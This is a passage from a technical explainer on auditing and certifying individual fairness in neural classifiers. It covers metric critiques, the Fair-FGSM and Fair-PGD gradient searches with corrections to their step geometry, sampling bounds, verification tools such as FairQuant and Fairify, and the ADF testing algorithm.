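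Fleisher objects that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because choosing the metric requires knowing what is fair. He compares two university admissions systems. One has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, which makes its predictions more accurate because racism harms Black students' prospects. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both treat race as relevant, and each satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a suitable metric, so only a moral judgement can distinguish them.

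One reply, which Fleisher considers promising, is that a metric is still useful for combining moral judgements people have already made. An auditor can then use the condition to find violations in pairs that nobody had considered. This does not make individual fairness work as a definition, but an auditor only needs a standard to test against. Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

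Yeom and Fredrikson suggest starting with a finished model, finding the smallest metric of a simple type under which it is fair, and asking people whether that metric is reasonable. For the score z = 3x₁ − x₂ in the loan model, this metric is 3 times the difference in x₁ plus the difference in x₂. People can then debate whether x₁ should count three times as much as x₂.

The reply works only if people's judgements can be combined into a sound metric. Fleisher warns that if the arbiters share a bias, averaging more of their judgements will not remove it. Some values may also have no common scale. An admissions committee may be unable to choose between a talented scientist and a committed volunteer, and still be undecided after the scientist's test score rises slightly. In that case, a single number cannot represent each applicant's merit, because the scientist's number would have to equal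 the volunteer's both before and after the improvement.

Even with a good metric, an unfair model can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Räz shows this by "folding" a fair model's scores. For example, scores up to 0.4 stay the same, scores from 0.4 to 0.6 are reversed so that 0.6 becomes 0.2, and higher scores fall by 0.4. No two scores end up further apart than before, so the new model still satisfies the condition. But a candidate who scored 0.6 now ranks below one who scored 0.4. If most people between 0.4 and 0.6 belong to one group, the change mainly harms that group's stronger candidates, and a search for similar people with different scores would not detect it.

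## Fair-FGSM and Fair-PGD

Doherty and colleagues use the gradient attacks Fair-FGSM and Fair-PGD for the inner problem in the double maximum δ*. For a fixed person x′, the attacks search for the similar person x″ whose score differs most from that of x′. Doherty and colleagues use random sampling for the outer maximum over x′.

Fair-FGSM adapts FGSM's step lengths to the fairness metric. However, the adapted step can produce an individual who does not count as similar to the original, and its direction still comes from the ordinary loss, which does not measure fairness.

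### The algorithm

Fair-FGSM starts from a person x′ with label y and works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient of the loss at x′. (For a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, average the gradient over sampled networks.)
2. Take the sign of each entry.
3. Multiply each sign by a step length for that feature and add the result to x′. The step length is ε/√θᵢ for a weighted norm and ε√Sᵢᵢ for a Mahalanobis distance.
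4. For a Mahalanobis distance, check whether the new point is within fairness distance ε of x′.
5. If it is not, use a line search to bring it back within that distance.

Here S is the matrix whose inverse appears in Doherty and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance. They describe Fair-PGD only briefly, as the same adaptation with consecutive gradients.

Giving each feature its own step length makes sense because a feature with a small weight can move further within the same fairness distance. With ε = 0.1, a feature with weight 0.25 moves by 0.2 and one with weight 4 moves by 0.05.

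The line search is easy because halving a change halves its fairness distance. If a change's fairness distance exceeds the limit ε, the attacker can multiply the change by ε and divide it by that distance, which puts it exactly on the limit. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule in a version of PGD for malware, credit and spam data.

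### Does the step stay within the limit?

Doherty and colleagues skip the check for weighted norms because they say the step is guaranteed to stay within the limit. Whether it does depends on the norm. Take the weighted Euclidean distance with weights (1, 4) and ε = 0.1. The step lengths are 0.1 and 0.05, so the fairness distance of the step is

√(1 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.05²) = √0.02 = 0.141.

Each feature moves as far as it could if it moved alone, so together they exceed the limit. If all n features have positive weights and nonzero gradients, the step has a fairness distance of ε√n. Benussi and colleagues use a 40-feature version of Adult, a set of census records for predicting income. If all 40 features met these conditions, a step with ε = 0.1 would have a fairness distance of 0.63 instead of 0.1.

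Doherty and colleagues do not specify p. The guarantee holds for a weighted max-norm, where the distance is the largest value of √θᵢ|x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ|, because each feature has its own limit. For a weighted norm with p = 1, the step in the example has a distance of 0.1 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.3, three times the limit.

Under a Mahalanobis distance, the people similar to x′ form an ellipsoid around it. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, prove that the maximum distance this ellipsoid extends along feature i is ε√Sᵢᵢ. Fair-FGSM moves every feature by its maximum at once, so it steps to a corner of the box that encloses the ellipsoid.

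The corner lies outside the ellipsoid except in degenerate cases. Only one point of the ellipsoid has the largest possible value of feature 1, and at that point feature 2 has changed by εS₁₂/√S₁₁. At a corner, the size of that change would be ε√S₂₂, which requires S₁₂² = S₁₁S₂₂, but then S has no inverse and the distance is undefined. The step stays inside if the gradient is nonzero for only one feature and S has no off-diagonal terms for that feature.

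The corner's distance beyond the limit depends on the signs of the steps. The earlier metric for income and neighbourhood score used the matrix [13, −12; −12, 13], whose inverse is S = [0.52, 0.48; 0.48, 0.52]. With ε = 0.1, both step lengths are 0.072. If both features rise, the new point is at distance 0.102, just over the limit of 0.1. If one rises and the other falls, the distance is 0.51, so the check and the line search are essential.

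The box is useful for a certificate because an upper bound that holds for everyone in the box also holds for everyone in the ellipsoid. An attack needs a point that is certainly in the ellipsoid. Wicker and colleagues also run PGD over the box and call the difference it finds a valid lower bound on the largest difference around a person, but that is true only if the point it finds is in the ellipsoid. They also show that the ellipsoid fills a rapidly shrinking share of a box as the number of features grows. When S is the identity matrix, the share is 79% with two features and 0.25% with ten.

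### The best linear step

Even after the line search, the step may point in a poor direction. Let g be the gradient of the quantity the attacker wants to increase. The best direction is that of the change r, within fairness distance ε, that most increases the linear approximation of that quantity.

Choose a matrix R with RRᵀ = S and write r = Ru. The fairness distance of r is then the ordinary Euclidean length of u, and the gain gᵀr equals (Rᵀg)ᵀu. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain is largest when u has length ε and points in the direction of Rᵀg. Converting back to r gives

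r = ε · Sg / √(gᵀSg),

with a gain of ε√(gᵀSg). A weighted Euclidean norm is the case in which S is diagonal with entries 1/θᵢ. If S is the identity, the formula reduces to the Euclidean version of FGSM.

Suppose S is the identity, ε = 0.1 and g = (1, 0.01), so the first feature matters far more than the second. Fair-FGSM steps to (0.1, 0.1), and the line search scales this back to (0.071, 0.071), for a gain of about 0.071. The best linear step is almost exactly (0.1, 0.001) and gains 0.1. Half of the sign step's squared distance comes from the second feature, which hardly affects the result. With 40 features of which only one matters, the scaled-back step would achieve just 16% of the best gain.

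The table shows each step applied to the applicant (0.2, 0.4) in the toy loan model, whose score before conversion to a probability is z = 3x₁ − x₂. The correct label is "approve", so the attack is meant to lower the approval probability, which starts at 0.55.

| Metric, with ε = 0.1 | Step | Change | Fairness distance | Difference in approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Euclidean, weights (1, 4) | Fair-FGSM before any check | (−0.100, 0.050) | 0.141 | 0.087 |
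| Weighted Euclidean, weights (1, 4) | Fair-FGSM scaled back | (−0.071, 0.035) | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Weighted Euclidean, weights (1, 4) | Best linear step | (−0.099, 0.008) | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| Mahalanobis, S = [0.52, 0.48; 0.48, 0.52] | Fair-FGSM before the check | (−0.072, 0.072) | 0.510 | 0.072 |
| Mahalanobis, S = [0.52, 0.48; 0.48, 0.52] | Fair-FGSM scaled back | (−0.014, 0.014) | 0.100 | 0.014 |
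| Mahalanobis, S = [0.52, 0.48; 0.48, 0.52] | Best linear step | (−0.071, −0.060) | 0.100 | 0.038 |

Under the weighted metric, δ* for this model is 0.076. If the rule allows a difference of δ = 0.08, the model is fair, but the unchecked step finds a difference of 0.087, so the auditor wrongly calls the model unfair. If the rule allows only 0.07, the model is unfair, but the scaled-back step never finds a difference above 0.062, whichever applicant it starts from, so the auditor wrongly passes the model.

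Under the Mahalanobis metric, the best linear step lowers both features, even though lowering x₂ on its own raises the score. This metric assigns a small distance to changes that move both features in the same direction, so x₁ can fall five times as far as in the scaled-back step. The score still falls overall because x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ in the model. A method that chooses each feature's direction separately cannot find this step.

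### Repeating the step

Fair-PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved score better than Fair-FGSM. But taking more steps does not correct their direction. When z is linear, as in the loan model, the gradient's signs never change. If each step is a shorter version of the Fair-FGSM step and the attacker scales back any change that is too long, the change gradually turns towards the same corner. Under the Mahalanobis metric in the table, it settles at (−0.014, 0.014), and the difference stays at 0.014 however many steps the attack takes.

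Using the gradient itself instead of its signs, as Erdemir and colleagues do, is not enough either. Scaling back each time would lead to (−0.021, 0.007), where the difference is 0.017, less than half the difference the best linear step gives.

An attacker can avoid the problem by searching over u instead of r. The ellipsoid then becomes a ball of radius ε, and scaling back becomes a true projection to the nearest allowed point. Euclidean PGD works in these coordinates, and if it starts at x′, its first step points in the best linear direction. Like any PGD attack, it can still get stuck at a local maximum.

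Although clipping to the valid range cannot increase the fairness distance under a weighted norm, because it only shortens the change to each feature separately, it can do so under a Mahalanobis distance. For example, suppose an applicant's first feature is 0.01 and the attack changes the features by (−0.07, −0.06), which is within the limit at a distance of 0.098. If features cannot be negative, clipping shortens the change to (−0.01, −0.06), and the distance rises to 0.18. The attacker therefore has to check the distance after clipping as well as before.

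### Loss and score difference

Fair-FGSM increases the loss, which depends on the person's label, so in a yes-or-no decision it lowers the score of someone labelled "approve" and raises the score of someone labelled "reject". Individual fairness doesn't involve labels, and giving a similar person a much higher score violates it as much as giving them a much lower one.

Suppose the model wrongly gives a creditworthy applicant a score of 0.02, while a similar person would get 0.6. The attack raises the loss by pushing the applicant's score below 0.02, so it can find a difference of at most 0.02 and misses the difference of 0.58. It might find this pair by starting from the other person and lowering their score, but only if the test includes that person or someone close to them.

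The loss is the right objective for a different definition of fairness. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) trains a model to keep its worst-case loss low on hypothetical populations with changed sensitive attributes. Under this definition, fairness depends on how well the model performs for similar people, so the labels matter. Benussi and colleagues' training method instead looks for the similar person x″ who maximises |f(x′) − f(x″)|, which matches the ε-δ definition.

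An attack that maximises this absolute difference directly has no gradient direction to follow at its starting point, x″ = x′, because the difference is zero and the absolute value has a kink there. The simplest solution is to run the attack twice from each person, once to raise the score and once to lower it, and keep the larger difference. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as running the loss-based attack once with each label. It takes twice as long but needs no correct labels.

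For a single network, the attacker can follow the gradient of z instead of the gradient of the probability. The probability always rises with z, so both are highest at the same x″, and using z avoids the vanishing gradients that occur when the network is very confident. But the final comparison must use probabilities, because the same change in z can change the probability a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another.

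The direction of the search also matters for the pass mark. Doherty and colleagues define δ* with an absolute value, but their second equation, which states the test for the outer problem, leaves it out. In the notation used here, it requires

max over x′ of [ f(x″) − f(x′) ] ≤ δ,

where x″ is the person the attack found. Read literally, this counts only increases in the score. When the attack succeeds in lowering the score of someone labelled "approve", the difference is negative, and that person passes however large the drop. In the loan example, a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 would pass even with δ = 0. In the Adult data that Benussi and colleagues use, one class contains 24% of the people and the other 76%. Depending on which class the score refers to, successful attacks on everyone in that class would count as passes.

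The omission is probably a misprint, since the paper's definition and first equation both include the absolute value. But the formula for the share of people who pass also omits it, so anyone implementing the method from the printed equations would need to restore it in both places. *Fairness Through Uncertainty* (Stephens Kehoe, 2024), a master's dissertation that reuses the Fair-FGSM code, takes the absolute difference.

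### Sensitive features

If a sensitive feature has weight zero, the step length ε/√θᵢ is undefined, and only the range of valid values limits how far the feature can move. Stephens Kehoe gives gender an infinite limit and sets it to 1 in practice, because all inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each of the other features has a limit between 0 and 0.2. The set of similar people is then a box, which avoids the geometric problem with Euclidean distances.

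The sign of the gradient can still prevent the attack from comparing a person with someone of the other gender. Suppose the data code men as 0 and women as 1, and a male applicant labelled "approve" would get a higher score as a woman. The attack raises the loss by lowering the score, so it changes his gender code from 0 to −1, which is not a valid code. Clipping returns the code to 0, and the attack never compares him with a woman. The simple attribute-flip test would have found this difference. The printed formulas for Fair-FGSM in both papers include no clipping, so an attacker who follows them exactly compares the applicant with a person whose gender code is −1.

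Searching in both directions solves this problem, but the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and going from 0 to 1 is a large one. A sensitive feature usually has few values, so it is safer to try them all. The attacker sets the sensitive features to each combination of values in turn and uses gradients to change only the other features. If sex has two values in the data and race has five, this takes 10 runs per person, or 20 if each run is repeated in both directions.

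Learned Mahalanobis metrics can cause the opposite problem, a sensitive feature that never moves. Benussi and colleagues train a model to predict the sensitive feature from the other features, and use its weights to find the directions in which those features reveal it. They then set S = I − P, where I is the identity matrix and P projects onto these directions. They use S in the distance, so movement along a sensitive direction adds nothing to the distance. Wicker and colleagues define S the same way but print S⁻¹ in the distance. This S has no inverse if there is any sensitive direction. If an attacker calculated the Fair-FGSM step lengths from this S, a feature that lies entirely in the sensitive directions would have Sᵢᵢ = 0 and would never change, although the intended metric lets it change freely.

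### Categories and impossible people

Most of the 40 features in the Adult data are not quantities. Datasets often one-hot encode a category such as occupation, giving each possible value its own column. A person has 1 in one column and 0 in the rest. With three occupations, a clerk might be (1, 0, 0). A gradient step of 0.1 could turn this into (0.9, 0.1, −0.1), which does not represent any occupation. If the column limits are 1, clipping could produce (1, 1, 1), a person with all three occupations, or (0, 0, 0), a person with none.

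A real change of occupation moves two columns by 1 each. If both have weight 1 in a Euclidean metric, the fairness distance is √2, or 1.41. With ε = 0.1, people with different occupations are therefore never similar, and the attack should not change those columns. A change of occupation would fit within the limit only if each column's weight were at most 0.005. An attacker could then try every occupation, as with the sensitive feature, and use gradients for the remaining quantities. Benussi and colleagues do not need this workaround because their certificate uses a mixed-integer solver, which can restrict variables to whole numbers.

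Erdemir and colleagues mask features that an attacker cannot change, such as permissions that malware may need to work, by setting the allowed change to zero. A fairness test requires different masks because it compares two people rather than measuring what one person could do. To test a loan model for discrimination, for example, an auditor has to change an applicant's race, even though applicants can't change it themselves.

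Even when every column has a valid value, the record may be unrealistic. Erdemir and colleagues give the example of age and number of dependents, which are correlated in credit data. An attack that changes them separately could produce a 19-year-old with six children. To keep correlated features consistent, they limit the attack with a Mahalanobis distance based on the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which allows larger changes along combinations of features that vary a lot in the data.

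A fairness metric specifies who deserves similar treatment, while the covariance matrix describes which combinations of features are common, so the metric can't replace the matrix. Two realistic applicants may be very different for the purposes of a loan, and an unrealistic applicant may be very close to a real one under the fairness metric. An auditor who wants both similarity and realism therefore needs two separate limits.

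The person x′ can also be unrealistic, since the outer maximum covers every possible input. Wicker and colleagues point out that global fairness protects a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. Starting from real records makes x′ realistic, but the x″ that the attack constructs can still be unrealistic. If the set of inputs includes unrealistic people, a violation involving one of them still disproves ε-δ fairness over that set, but it is weak evidence that the model treats any real applicant unfairly.

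To check a suspected violation, an auditor can round x″ to a valid record, with whole numbers where necessary and one value for each categorical feature, then recompute its fairness distance and run the model on it again. Rounding can move the record outside the distance limit or shrink the score difference. If the violation disappears, the auditor still cannot conclude that every valid person near x′ gets a similar score, because the attack searched records that could not describe real people.

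## From tested people to everyone: sampling bounds and certificates

Fair-FGSM and Fair-PGD search around one person at a time, so even a perfect search covers only the people an auditor starts from. To draw conclusions about everyone else, the auditor can test a random sample and generalise from it, or compute a certificate, which bounds the score difference for every pair of similar people without testing each pair.

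### Testing a random sample

Doherty and colleagues use a sample. They draw n people independently from a population and run the attack from each of them. A person passes if the attack finds no similar person whose score differs by more than δ. Let p be the share of the population that would pass, and p̂ the share of the sample that did. The two differ by at most θ, with probability at least 1 − γ, whenever

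n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

Here θ is the allowed error and γ is the chance of exceeding it. If both are 0.05, the formula gives ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 people are enough. Reducing θ to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445. The formula does not depend on the number of features or the size of the network, which makes it attractive for large models.

If all 738 people pass, the formula gives a lower bound of 95% on p, but a direct calculation gives a much tighter one. If a share q of the population would fail, each sampled person passes with probability 1 − q, and all n pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 738, this falls below 5% once q exceeds about 0.41%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.41% of the population would fail the same test. This limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 people, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3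 million.

After sampling, Doherty and colleagues report the smallest δ at which everyone in the sample passes, which is the largest difference the attack found. Their formula assumes δ was chosen before sampling, but the 0.41% limit still holds. If the whole population were ranked by the difference the attack would find for each person, more than 0.41% of people could rank above the highest person in the sample only if all 738 draws missed the top 0.41%, which happens about 5% of the time.

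### What a clean sample leaves open

The 0.41% limits how many people would fail, but not how badly. Suppose the attack would find a difference of 0.05 for 99.9% of applicants and 0.9 for the other 0.1%. The probability that a sample of 738 includes no one from the second group is 0.999⁷³⁸, or 48%. The auditor would then report 0.05 although δ* is at least 0.9. A sample cannot give an upper limit on the maximum over all people, although Doherty and colleagues describe their procedure as approximating that maximum. The share that would fail could still include many people, since 0.41% of a million applicants is 4,100.

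The result also applies only to the population that the auditor sampled. Doherty and colleagues describe sampling from the input space, and in one experiment they draw 100 records from the test data. Points spread evenly over the 40 features of the Adult data would mostly combine values that no real person has, so a low failure rate among them would be weak evidence about real applicants. Test records are more realistic, but applicants in another region may differ from them. If the group that fails is 0.1% of applicants in one state and 10% in another, a sample of 738 from the first state will include nobody from that group about half the time.

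Testing more people increases statistical confidence, but it doesn't correct for attacks that fail to find unfair treatment. A person passes if every similar person gets a similar score, but also if the attack gets stuck, so the share of people treated unfairly can be far above 0.41%. If a network is so confident that its gradients round to zero, Fair-FGSM never moves and finds a difference of zero for everyone, whether the test includes 738 people or a million.

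### Bounding every pair at once

Benussi and colleagues compute an upper bound on δ* by turning the search for the worst pair into a mixed-integer program. Tjeng and colleagues did the same for changes to a fixed image, but in Benussi's program both inputs are unknown. The program contains two copies of the network with the same weights, one for x′ and one for x″, and the solver maximises the difference between their outputs.

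The weighted sums in each layer are linear, but the activation functions are not, so the method divides each activation function's input range into intervals and encloses the curve between straight lines in each one. Where the curve bends downwards, the line joining the ends of an interval lies below the curve, and the tangent at the midpoint lies above it. For the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) between z = 0 and z = 1, the lower line gives 0.616 at the midpoint, where the true value is 0.622. The upper line gives 0.740 at z = 1, where the true value is 0.731. The solver can use any value between the two lines, and integer variables record which interval applies. With 32 grid points, the largest error is around 0.00001. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so enclosing it adds no error.

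A verifier that only checks labels can ignore the final sigmoid, because the label depends on the sign of z. A verifier that compares scores has to include the sigmoid.

The fairness metric needs a linear enclosure too. For a Mahalanobis distance, the method rotates the coordinates to match the axes of the ellipsoid of similar people, then encloses the ellipsoid in a box. In the earlier example with income and neighbourhood score, the ellipse fills 79% of the rotated box. The corners of the box are at fairness distance 0.141, so the solver also considers some pairs who do not count as similar. This can make the bound too high but never too low. (The full program in the paper has ε² where the derivation has ε, which is probably a misprint. With ε = 0.1, it would make the box ten times too narrow and invalidate the certificate.)

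The solver splits the problem into cases and always has an upper bound on the difference that any remaining case could contain. If time runs out, this bound is still a valid certificate. The solver also has a lower bound, but it applies to the enlarged problem, so a pair the solver finds may be a false alarm.

Benussi and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons on four datasets, stopping the solver after three minutes. For every network, the certified bound was above 0.5 once ε reached 0.25. They conclude that some similar people would fall into different classes. Two scores that differ by more than 0.5 lie on opposite sides of 0.5, but the bound is only an upper limit on the difference, and there may be no two similar people whose scores differ by that much. The conclusion requires such a pair, or a reason to think the bound is tight.

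The certified bounds tended to fall as networks got deeper. The differences that Doherty and colleagues found with their attacks also shrank with depth more often than not. An attack might find smaller differences in a deeper network because the network is harder to attack, but that would not lower a certified bound. The two trends together are therefore better evidence that depth helps than either is alone, although they come from different sets of networks.

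Benussi and colleagues also certified larger networks on the Crime data, which has 97 features describing communities and their rates of violent crime. The largest network had two layers of 2,048 neurons, and the solver still produced a useful bound in three minutes. The bound grew with the size of the network, which they attributed mainly to the time limit. The larger networks could also have been less fair, and an upper bound alone cannot separate the two explanations. Attacking the same networks could help, because larger differences found in the larger networks would mean that they were less fair.

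### Checking labels instead of scores

Several verifiers check whether similar people get the same label. CertiFair, by Khedr and Shoukry, joins two copies of a ReLU network and passes the result to an existing verifier, which, given enough time, either finds a violation or proves that there is none. Since almost every ordinary network has some violation, Khedr and Shoukry divide the input space into one part for each combination of categories, such as occupation and marital status, and report the share of parts with no violations.

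For an ordinary network trained on the Adult dataset, they certified 6.4% of the parts when similar people could also differ slightly in numerical features. Adding a penalty for unfairness during training raised this to 100% but lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.3%.

That 100% is a very strict result because of the decision-boundary problem described earlier. When the numerical features can take any value in their range, the verifier can certify a part only if everyone in it gets the same label. The fully certified network must therefore use only the categorical features and ignore age and working hours.

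Khedr and Shoukry also show that checking only the neighbourhood of the data can be misleading. In one test, the verifier found no violations near any training record but could certify only 57% of the parts of the full input space. Comparisons between their tests are less reliable. When they raised the allowed difference in numerical features from 0.02 to 0.03, the certified share rose from 6.6% to 66%. Counting more pairs as similar cannot remove violations from a fixed network, so something else must have changed, such as the network or how often the verifier finished.

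In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) mainly verify, over all possible inputs, the attribute-flip test, in which two people differ only in a sensitive feature. They use an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Each ReLU can be on or off, so n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. To reduce the number of cases, their tool divides the input space into parts and removes neurons that it can prove are always off within a part. If the problem is still too hard, it also removes neurons that were almost always off in simulations. The proof then applies only to the reduced network, and Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers could deploy that network instead.

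*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses faster but less exact bounds. For each part of the input space, it computes one range of outputs for women and another for men. Changing a person's sex never changes their label in that part if both ranges are entirely positive or both entirely negative, and always changes it if one range is entirely positive and the other entirely negative. Otherwise, the method splits the part in two along the feature that seems to affect the output most and repeats the computation on each piece.

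Their example is a small hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and years of experience from 0 to 5. This gives 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same score and experience. The ranges for all 30 pairs are inconclusive. Splitting by interview score certifies the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, and another split certifies the six with a score of 3, for a total of 18 pairs, or 60%. Computing the outputs for all 30 pairs shows that 24, or 80%, get equal treatment. Among the other six, a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets an output of 0.12 and an offer, while the equivalent man gets −0.48 and no offer.

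Kim and colleagues tested Fairify and FairQuant on 32 networks, including 25 that Biswas and Rajan had collected. FairQuant found violations in all 32, so none is completely fair. For one Adult network with 24 neurons, Fairify certified 0.03% of the input space in 32 minutes, and FairQuant certified 90.68% in about three seconds. These percentages are shares of all possible inputs, with every combination of values counted equally, not of real people. Kim and colleagues note that the method could use a realistic distribution instead.

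### Certifying an average

Wicker and colleagues take a sample of real records, find an upper bound on the score difference around each one, and average these bounds, which drops the requirement to cover every possible person. To allow for shifts in the population, they let the records move, provided that the average move stays within a set limit. The certificate bounds the average score difference after the worst such shift.

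For each record, they take the feature-aligned box described earlier and calculate the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. This takes about as long as running the network twice. The box is looser than the rotated one that Benussi and colleagues use. In the example with income and neighbourhood score, the ellipse fills only 30% of the feature-aligned box.

The loan model shows another reason the bound can be loose. For the applicant (0.2, 0.4), suppose similar applicants can differ by up to 0.1 in each feature. The score z then lies between −0.2 and 0.6, and the approval probability between 0.450 and 0.646. Wicker and colleagues use the width of this range, 0.196, as the bound. But the applicant's own probability is 0.55, so a similar applicant's probability can differ from it by at most 0.10. The range is exact, but the bound is almost twice the true value because it compares the two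 extremes with each other. In a network with hidden layers, the range itself is also too wide, because the method treats neurons as if they could reach their extremes independently.

The certified quantity is an average, so it can hide severe cases. An average of 0.05 could mean a difference of 1 for 5% of people and no difference for the rest. The certificate does offer some protection against a change of population, which a random sample does not. In one experiment, Wicker and colleagues trained networks on census data from California and chose the budget by measuring how much the data differed between US states. Their upper bounds were higher than the values they calculated for the other states, and reasonably close to them for networks trained to be certifiable.

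### How large a network can be certified?

Benussi and colleagues wrote that their method works on networks with thousands of neurons. A year later, a paper by Wicker and colleagues said that certifying the whole input space is possible only for networks with a few dozen neurons, and cited the Benussi method and CertiFair among its examples. The table shows what each method achieved.

| Method | What it checks | Network | Result |
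|---|---|---|---|
| Benussi and colleagues | Largest score difference between any two similar people | 4,096 neurons, 97 features | Useful but looser bound after 3 minutes |
| Khedr and Shoukry | Same label for all similar people | 60 neurons | 95% of parts certified after fairness training |
| Biswas and Rajan | Same label when only the sensitive feature changes | 200 neurons, 13 features | Nothing certified after 36 minutes |
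| Kim and colleagues | Same label when only the sensitive feature changes | 200 neurons, 13 features | 25% of inputs certified in 8 minutes |
| Kim and colleagues | Same label when only the sensitive feature changes | 10,000 neurons, 6 features | 98% of inputs certified and 2% proved unfair in 101 seconds |
| Wicker and colleagues | Average score difference near a sample | 512 neurons | Bounds of 0.04 to 0.07 after fairness training |

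The two claims mostly concern different tasks. A limit of a few dozen neurons is fair for exact verification by CertiFair and for training with a mixed-integer solver. Wicker and colleagues cite training times of up to 12 hours with such a solver for a network with 32 hidden neurons. But the limit is too low for obtaining any certificate at all over the whole input space, because Benussi and colleagues got a valid bound for a large trained network, although their bounds were looser for larger networks.

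The number of neurons is a poor measure of how hard a network is to certify. Kim and colleagues resolved every input to a network with 10,000 neurons but only six features, including the sensitive one. For a 200-neuron network with 13 features, they left 75% of the inputs undecided. Each extra feature adds another direction in which to split the input space, so the number of parts can grow very quickly.

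### Training networks that are easier to certify

Certificates are usually weak for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind, so some researchers include the bound in training. Benussi and colleagues use their solver to find the worst similar person for each training record and penalise the difference in score. On the Adult data, training this way took 121 minutes for a network with eight hidden neurons, compared with 17 seconds for sensitive subspace robustness, which uses PGD to find similar people. For a network with 100 hidden neurons, it took nine hours, but the certified bound was 0.0007, compared with 0.042 for the PGD-based method.

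Wicker and colleagues replace the solver with their faster ranges and can train a network of 4,096 neurons in under an hour on a laptop. In a task that predicts income from census data, their strictest training lowered the certified average from 1.000 to 0.042, but accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. A network trained with the PGD-based method had a certified average of 0.995, which is almost no guarantee because scores can never differ by more than 1. Training against an attack may have made that network fairer, but the certified result does not show it.

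Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to start with a fair network and keep it fair. Their initial network has tiny random weights and gives nearly everyone the same answer, so Fairify can prove that changing the sensitive feature never changes the label. The proof took 2 to 38 minutes on six datasets. On a trained Adult network, Fairify finished only 21 of 16,000 parts in 178 minutes. During training, they randomly replace some of the sensitive values, with a probability chosen so that the average update does not favour any group. On the census data, this slowed training by only 2%.

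Zhang and Sun's theorem covers the expected update, so a particular training run could still introduce a violation. They nevertheless treat the trained network as proved fair and see no need to verify it again. They did test it on held-out records by changing the sensitive feature, and every record passed in all nine tasks.

Testing whether a decision changes with the sensitive feature alone needs no gradient attack, because a program can try every value of that feature and will find any violation around a tested person. If none of the 6,512 census records fails, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.05% of the population would fail. The credit dataset has only 200 test records, which raises the limit to 1.5%.

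Zhang and Sun also tested networks trained by the method of Benussi and colleagues, which limits differences in score but can still let the label change. When they changed age in the census data, 92.8% of records kept the same label, compared with 96.8% for an ordinary network.

A network that never receives the sensitive feature passes the attribute-flip test automatically, so verifying this property is mainly useful for an existing network that does receive it.

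Another approach is to repair a network after training. Zhang and Sun cite NeuFair, a 2024 method, as an example, and note that such methods often lack formal guarantees.

### Gaps between attacks and certificates

Running an attack and a certifier on the same network gives a lower and an upper bound on its unfairness. Wicker and colleagues did this for a network with two layers of 16 neurons, and the gap between the bounds grew to almost a factor of ten as they raised the budget for shifts in the population from 0.01 to 0.2. Some of the gap must come from the certificate, which can be nearly twice the true value even for the loan model. PGD may also have missed larger differences, but the two bounds alone do not show how much each contributed. The real gap could be wider, because PGD searched the whole box and may have counted people who are not similar under the metric.

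The gap can also be measured as the share of inputs left undecided. FairQuant classified every input as fair or unfair for the seven networks that Kim and colleagues trained on Compas, a dataset about reoffending. At the other extreme, for an Adult network with 128 neurons, FairQuant certified 19% of inputs and found 71,012 violations, but left 81% of inputs undecided.

A search can fail when violations are rare. On one network trained on German credit data, Fairify ran for 30 minutes without finding a violation. FairQuant found nine in just over a second and certified 99.8% of the inputs as fair, so at most about 0.2% can be unfair. An auditor who tested 738 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the input space would have more than a one-in-five chance of finding no violations, even with a perfect test for each input.

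If the only question is whether a network is fair everywhere, a single violation is enough to answer it, so it makes sense to run a quick attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack finds nothing. Violations are often easy to find. α,β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, found a counterexample within seconds when Kim and colleagues gave it two joined copies of a network.

An early attack is less useful for measuring how much of the input space is fair, because one violation doesn't show whether everyone else in the same part is treated fairly. FairQuant therefore looks for violations only after it has split a part 15 times, and then tests up to ten random inputs. If it finds a violation, it stops splitting and leaves the whole part undecided, even though most people in it may get equal treatment. Kim and colleagues expect that deeper splitting would resolve more of these cases but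 take longer.

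## Other gradient searches for unfair treatment

Fair-FGSM and Fair-PGD search around one person for a similar person with a different score. Gradient-based software-testing tools instead collect as many pairs of records as they can that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but get different decisions from the model. Other gradient-based methods shift a whole population at once and measure how much the model's loss rises.

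### Collecting pairs with ADF

*White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), the first of these testing tools designed for deep networks. ADF uses the attribute-flip test, which solves the inner problem by trying every protected value. The gradient therefore helps only with the outer problem of deciding whom to check.

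Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, describe the algorithm in more detail. It works as follows:

1. Sort the training records into clusters, usually four, and draw starting records, called seeds, from each cluster in turn.
2. Try the other values of the seed's protected attribute. If any of them changes the decision, keep the pair and go to line 5.
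3. Otherwise, take the version whose score differs most from the seed's, and compute the gradient of the loss for both records.
4. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected feature, move that feature by one unit in that direction in both records. Clip invalid values and return to line 2, up to ten times.
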